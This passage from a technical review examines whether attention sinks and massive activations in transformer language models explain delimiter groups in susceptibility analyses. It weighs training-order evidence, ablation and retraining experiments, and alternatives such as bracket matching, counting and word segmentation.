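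| Wang and colleagues | 3 million parameters | Separate white-space group visible | 9,000 | 0.9 billion |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 million parameters | Bands visible, fin partly reattached | 17,500 | 1.8 billion |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 million parameters | Final form | 49,900 | 5 billion |

White-space targets in one model begin to move after at most a tenth as many training tokens as first-token sinks take to appear in the other. At that token count, the sinks coincide with the bands and the induction circuit. If training is measured in steps, the sinks appear at about the time the white-space targets begin to move, which would fit a sink explanation.

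Two findings give some reason to compare models by training steps rather than tokens. The leading dimensions settled after a similar number of steps in the 51-million-parameter model and in Pythia-410M, although Pythia-410M had by then been trained on over 30 times as many tokens. Gu and colleagues also found that changing only the batch size had no effect on sinks. But step counts aren't fully comparable across models either, because sinks take more steps to appear when the learning rate is lower. The models also differ in depth, optimizer settings and weight decay.

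The dates also depend on what researchers count as an appearance. Suppose a query can attend to one sink and 63 other tokens, whose logits are all 0. The sink receives 30% of the attention when its logit is 3.3 and 90% when it is 6.3. If the logit grows at the rate Guo and colleagues prove for their simplified model, reaching 90% takes about 440 times as much training as reaching 30%. Sink logits in real models may grow at a different rate, but the example shows how much the choice of threshold can change a date.

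Even a close match in timing would be weak evidence, because much changes early in training. Between steps 900 and 9,000, the 3-million-parameter model learns common sequences, starts to use position and forms previous-token heads. Almost any mechanism that develops in this period would appear at about the same time as the white-space group.

### The order of events within one run

Within a single run, events fall in the same order whether they are dated by steps or by tokens. The clearest evidence against a sink explanation would be a delimiter group that is already distinct at a checkpoint where no head has a sink in that group's contexts. Testing this for the spacing fin would require measuring attention from about step 1,000, when white-space targets begin to move, and not only at step 9,000, when some of them have already separated. The measurements would have to include sinks at delimiters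 and weak sinks below the usual threshold of 0.3, because a metric that misses them could make sinks seem absent when they are present.

If sinks form before the delimiter group, they could cause it, but so could anything else the model has learned by then. If both appear together, the induction circuit or another development might have produced them. Sinks that form after the group could still change or maintain it, but they couldn't explain how it arose.

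The white-space group detaches in two of the four copies of the 3-million-parameter model. If sinks cause the detachment, their timing or strength should differ between those two copies and the other two. If neither differs, the detachment must have another cause.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* comes closest to providing the data for such comparisons. It counts sink heads and induction heads at successive checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each, but it doesn't measure susceptibilities. Pythia-14M is a more obvious choice because its clusters are already known and its checkpoints are public, but those checkpoints may be too far apart. There are none between steps 512 and 1,000, while the model goes from about 1.1 to 2.1 billion training tokens. That gap covers most of the range in which sinks emerged in Gu and colleagues' model. If sinks and delimiter groups both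 formed within it in Pythia-14M, the public checkpoints couldn't show which came first.

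## Experiments that remove or alter sinks

The order of events in training can only rule out causes. To establish one, researchers have to change the sinks or the massive activations and see what else changes. They have done this by editing a trained model while it runs, or by training a new model with one setting or component changed. Neither kind of experiment appears to have measured susceptibilities, so the results are only indirect evidence about delimiter groups. They do show what sinks and massive activations contribute to a model, and whether either can exist without the other.

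### Overwriting massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran text through two LLaMA2 models up to the layer where massive activations first appear (layer 2 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 4 in the 13-billion-parameter model). They overwrote those few values and let the remaining layers run as usual. The table gives the average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks and the perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so guessing at random among LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000.

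| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | LLaMA2-7B: accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | LLaMA2-13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did no harm. The models therefore depend heavily on the massive values, but not on any information they might contain about a particular text. The means came from 100 other texts, so they can't contain information about the one being read. The values also hardly vary between texts. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averages −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1% of the average's magnitude.

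Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations, including those at the first full stop or newline in LLaMA2-7B, act as biases, like the constant b in y = Wx + b. Later layers depend on a large value at that position, but the value doesn't encode what kind of sentence has just ended.

A constant can still have a variable effect, because each head decides how much attention to give it. The output of a head at position i, before the final matrix, splits into two parts:

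oᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ (over the sink tokens) + Σ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ (over all other tokens)

Mean replacement holds the sink's value vector nearly constant, but the sink's contribution to the attention output also depends on the weight Aᵢⱼ, which varies with the query at position i. In one short text, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that this contribution was almost the same at every position. Heads that are dormant only in some contexts behave differently.

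Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink when the next token is a word, and 40% when it is a closing bracket. Replacing the massive activations with their means would barely change either figure, so perplexity would stay the same even if the model relied on the difference. The experiment is evidence against a sink explanation in which massive values carry information about delimiters, but not against one in which the amount of attention on the sink differs between contexts.

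### Models that hardly need massive activations

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on their 18 models and found that zeroing is often harmless. These are some of the perplexities on Wikipedia articles, with a start token in the input:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
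| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

They found no reliable way to predict which models would perform worse. Models tend to depend more on massive activations when these rise sharply in the first few layers, stay level and then drop near the end, but Gemma-7B is an exception.

Some of the edits may have been harmless because they change only a single layer. In models such as OPT and Phi-2, massive activations build up gradually over many layers, so later layers could rebuild what the edit removed. Unchanged perplexity could therefore mean either that the model doesn't use its massive activations or that later layers restored them.

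Mean replacement left perplexity almost unchanged in nearly every case. The clearest exceptions were two Gemma-3 models without a start token, where perplexity rose from 8.47 to 9.00 (4 billion parameters) and from 14.35 to 14.91 (12 billion). Both models can have massive activations at content words such as "polished". Owen and colleagues used one mean for first tokens and another for all later ones, and the later mean may fit poorly if the massive values in these models vary somewhat from word to word.

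### Weight decay and the position of the sink

By the time training ends, a network has adapted to its sinks, so damage from removing them doesn't show that it needed them in the first place. Retraining can test that. Gu and colleagues varied the training of their 60-million-parameter model. Weight decay had a strong effect:

| Weight decay | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
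| 0 | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (standard) | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.13% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Sinks form without weight decay, and a moderate amount makes them more common while predictions get slightly worse. At a weight decay of 5.0 the sinks disappear, but the model also predicts much worse, with a perplexity of about 190 compared with 41 at zero. If such a model lacked delimiter groups, we could not tell whether the missing sinks or the poor training was responsible.

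Sinks also disappear when a model is trained on too little text. Gu and colleagues attribute sinks to effective training on enough data, and overfitting apparently does not explain the disappearance.

Training the same model on altered sequences can move its sink to another position. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the share of heads with a sink at the first position rose to 27.03%. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second position, where 14.08% of heads had one, compared with 1.98% at the first. Randomizing only the second token left the sink at the first position. Putting a fixed token in the second or third position of every sequence also moved the sink to that position.

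In another variant, every position could attend to all of the first five tokens, and the model wasn't trained to predict those five. The sink then appeared on one of the five, not always the first, and the massive activations appeared with it. Gu and colleagues also limited each position to a window of recent tokens. Positions near the beginning still used the first token as a sink, but later positions did not use the oldest token in their window as one. No sinks formed when the windows were small.

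All these changes involve fixed positions at or near the start of a sequence, and none moved the sink to a kind of token, such as the full stop, that can occur anywhere. They show that training can determine where a sink forms, but not how one forms at a delimiter in the middle of a text.

### Start tokens and packing

Barbero and colleagues tested whether the start token itself matters. Before training, developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, which is called packing. Under the ordinary causal mask, a token can then attend to an earlier, unrelated document in its sequence. A document mask prevents this. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens under both masks, with different uses of the start token, and then tested them with and without it:

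| Mask | Start token in training | Start token in test | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | None | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Causal | Always in first position | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Causal | Always in first position | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Document | None | No | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Document | Before each document | Yes | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Document | Before each document | No | 50.24% | 2.68 |
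| Document | Always in first position | Yes | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Document | Always in first position | No | 0.00% | 7.78 |

A model can form a sink on whatever token comes first, so it doesn't need a start token. But if the start token was always in first position during training, the model comes to depend on it, and removing it eliminates the sink and raises perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The model doesn't develop this dependence if the start token only marked the beginning of each document.

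Barbero and colleagues see this as support for their theory that sinks limit over-mixing, since some token at the front always becomes the sink. The causal-mask results also matter for testing the 3-million-parameter model, which was trained with a start token at the beginning of every sequence. By analogy with the second and third rows, it probably has a sink at that token, and testing it without the token would damage its predictions in general. Any change in its susceptibilities could then come from that damage rather than from the missing sink.

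### Giving surplus attention somewhere else to go

If a sink is only a place for surplus attention, a model should stop using a real token when it has an artificial alternative. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a GPT-2 model one extra key k′ and one extra value v′, which the model learns in training and which are the same for every text:

output = softmax( Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d ) [V ; v′]

The model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and had no massive activations. A third GPT-2, with a learned sink token at the front of every sequence, still had them.

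Gu and colleagues separated the contributions of the key and the value:

| Addition | Heads with a sink at the addition | Heads with a sink at the first token | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | Yes |
| Key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | No |
| Key, with a value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | No |
| Value only | – | 17.53% | Yes |

All four models had validation losses of 3.72 or 3.73. A key with a value of zero can replace the first token as the sink, so the sink doesn't have to contribute anything to the output. When Gu and colleagues gave the extra key a fixed value, the sink moved back to the first token as they made that value longer. In one series, making the value 20 times as long reduced the share of heads with a sink at the extra key from 70.03% to 1.51%, while 25.88% of heads had a sink at the first token.

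A model with an extra key is "sink-free" only in the sense that no token in the text is a sink. A head can still attend to the key and do nothing. A delimiter group could therefore survive in such a model if it arises because certain heads are dormant in certain contexts, but it should disappear if it depends on attention to a particular token.

Adding extra keys and values doesn't always remove massive activations. Owen and colleagues added them to a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, and its largest activation was 1,512, compared with 1,416 without them. Attention concentrated on the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6, but returned to the start token in later layers. Gu and colleagues removed massive activations from a much smaller LLaMA-style model by the same method, so the architecture alone can't explain the failure. Owen and colleagues put a start token before every document,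 and that token may have competed with the extra key, but they didn't test this.

### Attention weights that need not add up to one

A more direct approach is to remove the constraint that creates surplus attention, which is that a head's weights must sum to 1. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns each logit s into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other logits. Nine tokens with logits of −4 receive a combined weight of only 0.16, so low logits on every token can effectively switch a head off.

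When Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 18.18% to 0.44%, and the validation loss improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to add up to one, the share rose to 30.24%. The normalization, rather than the shape of the exponential function, is therefore responsible for the sinks.

The result held in models with a billion parameters, where the share was 2.46% with sigmoid attention and 45.11% with softmax. The sigmoid model had a loss of 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax, and no massive activations. Gu and colleagues had to divide each sigmoid weight by the total to compute a sink score. The score therefore measures how a head distributes its attention but not how much it attends overall, so a head that is switched off can still have a high or a low score.

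### Massive activations without sinks, and sinks without massive activations

Extra keys and sigmoid attention remove token sinks and massive activations together, so they can't show whether one depends on the other. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* was designed to answer that question. Its starting point is the pre-norm arrangement of most current models, in which each block receives a normalized copy of the hidden state h and adds its raw output to the original:

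h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Nothing limits the size of F's output, so extreme values can enter the residual stream and stay there. Normalization then makes the hidden states of tokens that share these values nearly identical. For example, (1000, −500, 1, 2) and (1000, −500, −3, 0.5) both become approximately (1.79, −0.89, 0, 0). A head can therefore learn one key direction that identifies every token with massive activations.

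According to the same study, RMSNorm enlarges the embeddings of full stops and newlines in the early layers. This leads several heads to attend mostly to the delimiter itself, whatever precedes it, much as a first token must attend to itself. The feed-forward block then processes the delimiter like a first token. This explanation of delimiters is incomplete for LLaMA2-7B, because if the preceding context doesn't matter, every full stop should develop massive activations, but only the first one does.

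To test which parts are necessary, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained LLaMA-style models with 7 billion parameters. Their text gives a budget of 100 billion tokens per model, although the listed 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens come to 10 billion. The table shows a selection of the results:

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
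| Second normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention layers in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
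| Loss counted only at positions 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

The second normalization limits what a block can add. Each hidden state has 4,096 entries, so without the learned scale, no entry of a normalized vector can exceed √4096 = 64. The largest activation falls by a factor of seven, or about 40 in the stricter variant, while the share of heads with a sink hardly changes. Dynamic Tanh squashes each entry separately, so one extreme value can't shrink the others, but sinks still become more common. The model still uses the first token as a sink but identifies it differently. The study doesn't report medians for the other models, so only the value of 92 is certain not to be massive by the usual definition.

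Attention sinks also persisted in other experiments that reduced or moved massive activations. When Owen and colleagues used Dynamic Tanh in their billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, and attention remained concentrated, though less strongly. Gu and colleagues moved the normalization from before each block to after it. They still found first-token sinks in 13.54% of heads, but the massive activations appeared only in the values about to be normalized, not in the hidden states passed to the next layer.

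A different intervention acts on the gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust the weights. A token that many later positions attend to also collects gradients from all of them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports a 2026 study in which Chen and colleagues show that a large hidden state can protect the token from this. The larger the root mean square of the hidden state x, the smaller the gradient that can flow back through the normalization:

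‖gradient at x‖ ≤ ‖γ‖∞ · ‖gradient after normalization‖ / rms(x)

Here ‖γ‖∞ is the largest of the normalization's learned weights. If the hidden state becomes ten times larger, the limit becomes ten times smaller. Chen and colleagues then used a modification they call V-scale to weaken the gradients that flow back through the value vectors. Massive activations shrank, but the sinks persisted. This suggests that massive activations can be a response to sinks during training, not only a means of producing them.

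The evidence for the reverse case, massive activations with few sinks, is weaker. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the training loss only from position 1,024 onwards, the largest activation grew tenfold and the share of heads with a sink fell to 13.0%. They conclude that sinks mainly help a model make predictions from nearby tokens. But they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and these models were never trained to make predictions at such early positions. The heads might still have sinks in longer texts, which this measurement would have missed.

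The measurement also disadvantages delimiters. It can count a token anywhere in the first half of the text as a sink, but it averages the attention to that token over all 64 positions, including earlier ones that cannot attend to it. To pass the threshold of 0.3, the first token must receive an average of 30% of the attention from all 64 positions, while a full stop at position 32 must receive an average of 58% from the 33 positions that can attend to it.

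The two versions of the sink explanation therefore need separate tests. If a group persisted after a change that suppressed massive activations, a sink could still be responsible for it. A correlation wouldn't be enough either, because removing weight decay tripled the size of massive activations while making sinks less common, and training for twice as long had the opposite effect.

Massive activations can arise without feed-forward blocks, their usual source. The 7-billion-parameter model made only of attention layers reached a value of 637, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute to gradual accumulation over many layers. The lack of feed-forward blocks in the 3-million-parameter model therefore does not rule out massive activations, but they remain unlikely there because it has only two attention layers, compared with 64 in the larger model.

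Sinks are also less common when heads are small. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut the query and key vectors from 128 dimensions to 8, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 4.1%, probably because fewer dimensions leave less room to separate the sink's key from the others. The 3-million-parameter model uses 32 dimensions. At that size, the large models had sinks in 27.9% of heads, or 41.1% when they had four times as many heads. Short vectors would therefore make sinks less common in the small model but wouldn't rule them out.

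### Gated attention

Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a gate could make sinks unnecessary. A gate multiplies the output of a head by a number that the model computes, so the head can turn itself down without attending to a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several kinds:

| What determines the gate | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 3,818 |
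| Current hidden state, one gate per head | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 316 |
| Current token's embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Position in the text | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 in all of these models. Sinks nearly disappeared when each head had a gate that depended on the hidden state, which lets the gate respond to all the text so far. A constant gate had little effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks act as gates that depend on the input.

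The most informative gate for delimiter groups uses only the embedding of the token the model has just read, such as a full stop, and no context. It removed about a third of the sinks, so the identity of the last token can replace only part of what sinks do. The rest depends on context, as do the clusters in Pythia-14M that separate brackets after function names from brackets before multiple-choice options. This makes it more plausible that sinks help to separate such clusters, although a context-dependent gate could equally separate contexts unrelated to delimiters.

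### Loss on delimiter targets

All the studies described here evaluate their models by average loss, perplexity or benchmark scores. None reports the loss on brackets, punctuation or white space separately, and an average can hide a large change in a small class of targets. If closing brackets made up 1% of tokens and their average loss doubled from 0.5 to 1.0 in a model without sinks, the overall loss would rise by 0.005, and a perplexity of 10.10 would become 10.15. Equally good models in these experiments differ by more than that.

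Sun, Chen and colleagues found that giving GPT-2 extra keys and values did not affect its performance. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment and found lower scores, throughout training, on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. They warn against relying on validation loss alone. Neither measure tests delimiters separately, so a modified model could match the original on both and still predict closing brackets or indentation differently.

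Zeroing, by contrast, raises LLaMA2's perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. Loss must have risen on almost every kind of target, so a rise on delimiters is not evidence that zeroing affects them specifically. To test for a specific effect, researchers would have to compare the change in loss on delimiters with the change on other targets that were equally easy to predict beforehand. Models in which zeroing does only moderate harm, such as Gemma-2-9B and Falcon-2-11B, would suit this comparison better than LLaMA2.

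## Other explanations: bracket matching, counting and segmentation

One study has come close to testing the sink explanation. It concluded that sinks could not explain why certain delimiters behaved unusually, but it identified those delimiters through a prediction error, not through susceptibilities. More specific mechanisms, such as bracket matching and counting, may explain some of the delimiter groups better than sinks do.

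### A failed prediction that picked out delimiters

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tried to predict a transformer's processing from averages alone. They worked with token types, meaning entries in the vocabulary, such as the comma in general as opposed to one comma in a text. For each head, they measured Pₛₜ, the average attention that tokens of type s give to tokens of type t. The head's average update to type s is then roughly

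ẑₛ = Σₜ Pₛₜ · v(cₜ)

where cₜ is the average hidden state of type t and v(cₜ) is the head's value vector for that average. Starting from the token embeddings, they added these updates, applied the MLP to the result and went on to the next layer, without running any text through the model.

They did this for the 1,000 most frequent token types, which make up about two-thirds of ordinary web text. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the predicted averages pointed in exactly the right directions. Averaged over layers, the similarity was 0.91 for GPT-2, 0.83 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.82 for Qwen-3-14B, but only 0.50 for Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta.

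The failure in Llama-3.2-3B came from the MLP in the second layer, which made the prediction error 17 times larger. An MLP is nonlinear, so its output for an average input can differ from its average output. For example, a unit that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged outputs 0 and 10 for the inputs −10 and 10. Its average output is 5, but its output for the average input is 0.

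The error grew by a factor of 12 for the median token type and 323 for the worst one, a single token made up of a closing bracket, a full stop and two newlines. Of the 50 types with the largest growth, 43 were newlines, punctuation marks or other tokens typical of clause boundaries. Adler and colleagues then tried to explain these boundary tokens. Sinks were an obvious candidate explanation because they first form at about this layer and often occur on such tokens.

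### Three sink accounts

The first explanation was that boundary tokens are themselves sinks. They received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens. But this attention came from different tokens than the ones that attended to the start token, so the boundary tokens were not substituting for the main sink. How much attention a token received also didn't predict how much its error grew.

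These boundary tokens are weak sinks at most. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first position receives 65% of all attention. Halfway through a 512-token text, the other 255 visible tokens would get about 0.14% each if the rest were split equally. A token with 1.7 times that share would get 0.23%, while the usual sink metric requires 30%. These figures are averages over all heads, so a boundary token could still be a strong sink in a few heads.

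According to the second account, boundary tokens have massive activations. Adler and colleagues compared magnitudes in the dimensions where massive activations occur and found a median of 0.71 for boundary tokens and 0.73 for content tokens.

The third account was that each type of boundary token mixes two populations, one with large values in those dimensions and one with small values. If half of all full stops had a value of 100 and half had 0, the average of 50 would describe none of them, and the MLP's output for that average could be badly wrong. But the distribution of values had a single peak. Values were 1.2 to 1.8 times higher at the beginnings and ends of phrases and sentences, a difference Adler and colleagues considered too weak and too gradual to explain the error.

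The second and third tests could miss rare cases. If a text has 50 full stops and only the first has massive activations, as in LLaMA2-7B, the median stays the same and a second peak would be hard to see. The tests therefore show only that a typical boundary token has ordinary values.

### Leaving out the delimiters

Adler and colleagues also repeated the analysis on new text without the 67 token types that consisted only of newlines, other white space or punctuation. The average cosine similarity was 0.43, slightly worse than before, which suggests that these tokens had not caused the failure. The largest errors moved to other common function words, such as "but", "is" and "the", and were just as concentrated. The ten worst types accounted for 54% of the error, compared with 53% originally.

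The remaining explanation has little to do with delimiters. About 25 of the MLP's 8,192 gates, which control how much of each signal passes through, produced 94.7% of the nonlinear part of the error. For very common function tokens, the prediction error from the first layer was large enough to push these gates into a different range. Adler and colleagues could not explain why only this model was so sensitive.

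Their account of massive activations is not entirely consistent. They report that the error was spread over many dimensions, with at most 1.2% in any massive-activation dimension, but their conclusion describes the output as concentrated in those dimensions. The case against sinks as the cause doesn't depend on this, but the exact role of massive activations in the failure remains unclear.

This is only limited evidence about susceptibility groups, because the study concerns tokens the model has already read, not targets, and uses one average for each token type. An average over all opening brackets, for instance, would hide any difference in sink use between the contexts that separate the bracket clusters in Pythia-14M.

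The model is also over 200 times larger than Pythia-14M, and the same error didn't occur in GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen-3 or even Llama-3.1-8B. It could not occur in the 3-million-parameter model, which has no MLP. The case is still a warning about this type of argument. Delimiters were heavily overrepresented among the anomalies and received extra attention, but neither fact explained the anomalies. The same two observations about a susceptibility group would be equally weak evidence for a sink.

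### Mechanisms for particular groups

The alternatives to the sink explanation are narrower, and no single one covers all the delimiter groups:

| Targets | Possible mechanism | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | Heads that match brackets | Ablations and susceptibilities in the 3-million-parameter model |
| Runs of spaces | Counting or repetition | Susceptibilities in the 3-million-parameter model |
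| Newlines in lines of limited width | Counting characters | A detailed study of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Single spaces and word starts | Word segmentation | Susceptibilities in the 3-million-parameter model |
| Newlines and words after punctuation | Information stored at the punctuation mark | Interventions in GPT-2 and other models |

Gordon and colleagues propose that patterns in the data explain the delimiter groups, and this explanation is compatible with these mechanisms. For example, a regularity in how brackets close could lead a model to develop bracket-matching heads.

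### Bracket matching

The evidence is strongest for closing brackets, because two different methods point to the same heads in the same model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) used ablation to identify three heads that help predict closing brackets: head 7 in the first layer (0:7) and heads 3 and 5 in the second (1:3 and 1:5). They are known as Dyck heads, after the Dyck languages, in which every closing bracket has a matching opening one.

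The three Dyck heads are among the five heads with positive loadings on Baker and colleagues' third principal component. Closing brackets have negative scores on it, so the signs fit the mechanism. A component's contribution to a head's susceptibility for a pair is the pair's score times the head's loading. If a closing bracket has a score of −2, the component contributes −0.8 for a head with a loading of 0.4 and +0.6 for a head with a loading of −0.3. Negative susceptibility means that a head expresses the pair, so on this component the Dyck heads express closing brackets more than the other heads do.

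The overlap is unlikely to be chance. Only 78 of the 4,368 ways to choose five heads out of 16 (1.8%) include all three Dyck heads. The second component matches the induction circuit exactly, which only one of the 4,368 choices would do. These figures don't account for the arbitrary overall sign of a component, which gives more opportunities for a match, but they help explain why Baker and colleagues find the bracket component less convincing than the induction component.

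Their other doubt concerns head 1:4, which also has a positive loading. Ablations had linked this head to verbs with a separate particle, as in "turned the light off", and to the slashes in web addresses. Baker and colleagues suggest that such patterns could count as brackets in a broad sense, since an early element calls for a later one. But they point out that the component also includes patterns other than brackets, and these might instead explain the head's loading.

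Bracket matching could also involve sinks without being caused by them. When no bracket is open, a Dyck head has nothing to match and might attend to the start token, as other heads do when they are dormant. When a bracket is open, the head would have to attend to it and use its value vector. Attention measurements could then show a clear difference in sink use between closing brackets and other targets, even though the group would exist because of the matching.

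The mechanism doesn't extend to opening brackets, which Wang and colleagues also label as delimiters but which have no earlier partner to match. It could plausibly cover some clusters in Pythia-14M, such as closing quotation marks and the dollar signs that close mathematical expressions. These are harder cases because the opening and closing tokens can be identical, so a token's role depends on whether one is already open. The Dyck heads are in a different model, so they are not direct evidence for these clusters.

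### Runs of spaces

The simplest alternative to a sink as an explanation for the spacing fin is repetition. In indented code, a space often follows a space, and a model can learn this from pairs of adjacent tokens. Suppose every indentation is eight spaces long. Seven of the eight spaces are followed by another space, so a model that uses only the last token would give another space a probability of 7/8. Its loss would be 0.13 for each further space and 2.08 for the first token after the run. A model that could count the spaces could predict the end of the run and avoid nearly all of this loss.

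Copying from an earlier line still requires counting. Within a run of spaces, most earlier spaces were followed by another space and a few by text, so an induction head couldn't determine where to stop by matching the current token alone. It would also need information about its position in the run.

Ordinary attention can provide such a count. A head could divide its attention equally among the last newline and all the spaces after it. The newline would then receive 25% of the attention after three spaces and 12.5% after seven. Because newlines and spaces have different value vectors, the head's output would change with the number of spaces. The 3-million-parameter model keeps position out of its value vectors, but this method doesn't need position there. The head would have to restrict its attention to the current run, and there is no direct evidence that any head in the model does this.

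Some evidence from GPT-2 suggests that attention to a start token can carry information about position. Adler and colleagues found five heads in the second and third layers whose output, for a given type of token, varied almost entirely in the part of the hidden state that encodes position. Three of these heads attend to the start token. Because the start token is always in the same place and has the same value vector, the variation presumably comes from how much attention it receives. A head that appears inactive because it attends to a sink may therefore help track position.

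Counting and sinks are compatible explanations for the spacing fin, because a head could count by varying its attention to a fixed token. Repetition is the simpler explanation if targets in the fin differ little with the number of preceding spaces, but it would not explain why they changed regularly with that number, if they did.

### Newlines in wrapped text

A newline in the middle of a sentence depends on a different kind of count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model counts the characters since the last newline, estimates the line width from earlier lines, and predicts a newline if the next word won't fit in the remaining space.

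The model represents the character count as a position along a curve in a small part of the hidden state. Some attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one representation relative to the other, so that the two align shortly before the end of a line. This computation depends on the text's layout. It explains why a newline becomes likely after one word but not after the previous one, which the presence of a sink does not explain.

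The count, however, involves a kind of sink. Several heads in the first layer attend to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spread their attention over the tokens that follow. Each head does this over a different range, and their combined output gives the count. Gurnee and colleagues compare the newline to an attention sink, but here its meaning matters because it marks where the line began. A metric based only on the amount of attention would not distinguish this newline from a token that lets a head do nothing.

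This mechanism could account for C465, the Pythia-14M cluster of newlines at the ends of wrapped lines in legal texts. A six-layer model may not be able to carry out all of it, but a rougher method might be enough for a cluster to form. If lines are about 70 characters long and a token has 4.5 characters on average, a newline comes after roughly 16 tokens. By counting tokens, the model could therefore give newlines a higher probability in about the right place, even without the exact length of each word.

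### Word segmentation and the tokenizer

Baker and colleagues interpret the first principal component as word segmentation, which they compare to infants learning to hear separate words in continuous speech. A language model has to predict whether the next token continues the current word or begins something new. Word endings continue the current word, while spaces and word starts begin something new, which fits the opposite signs of these two groups on the component.

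The tokenizer makes this decision more visible. The 3-million-parameter model's reduced vocabulary splits "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength", so the model has to predict two continuations within one word. After the word, the next token might be a space on its own or a space joined to the following letters. Both mean that the word has ended, which could explain why single spaces and word starts respond in similar ways. Closing brackets usually follow a word without a space, so it also makes sense that they fall on the same side as word endings in the analysis by Baker and colleagues.

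The evidence for segmentation is the order of the targets along the first component at the end of training. The component's size is not evidence, because the component was even larger at step 900, before word starts and word endings had moved apart. A large shared response can therefore exist without segmentation.

Segmentation also can't explain why the spacing fin is separate from the rest of the map. The first space in a run already ends the previous word, so the model has no new word boundary to detect at the second or third space. The tokenizer explains why the model receives so many separate spaces, but the model would still need to count or repeat them.

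Pythia-14M's larger vocabulary joins most single spaces to the following word, so segmentation would show up mainly in word starts. It would also tend to affect many heads together, and Gordon and colleagues remove most of this shared response before looking for clusters. Segmentation is therefore a reasonable explanation for the broad layout of the smaller model's map, but a poor one for the fine divisions among delimiters in Pythia-14M.

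### Punctuation as a store of information

A punctuation mark can also hold information about the words before it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that models record the sentiment of a phrase at later tokens that have no sentiment of their own, including commas. Removing the sentiment direction from every hidden state eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%.

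More recent work suggests that this role varies between models. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev et al., 2025) found that removing articles, commas and other minor tokens from a prompt lowered performance on tests of knowledge and long-text reasoning. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan et al., 2025) intervened on punctuation tokens at different layers and found that, in GPT-2, these tokens were necessary and sufficient to preserve performance at several layers. This was much less true of a DeepSeek model and not true of Gemma.

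A full stop that stores information would be a poor sink for the heads that read that information, although other heads could still use it as a sink. Different full stops could also have different roles. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the first full stop in a text could serve as a sink while later ones store information about their sentences.

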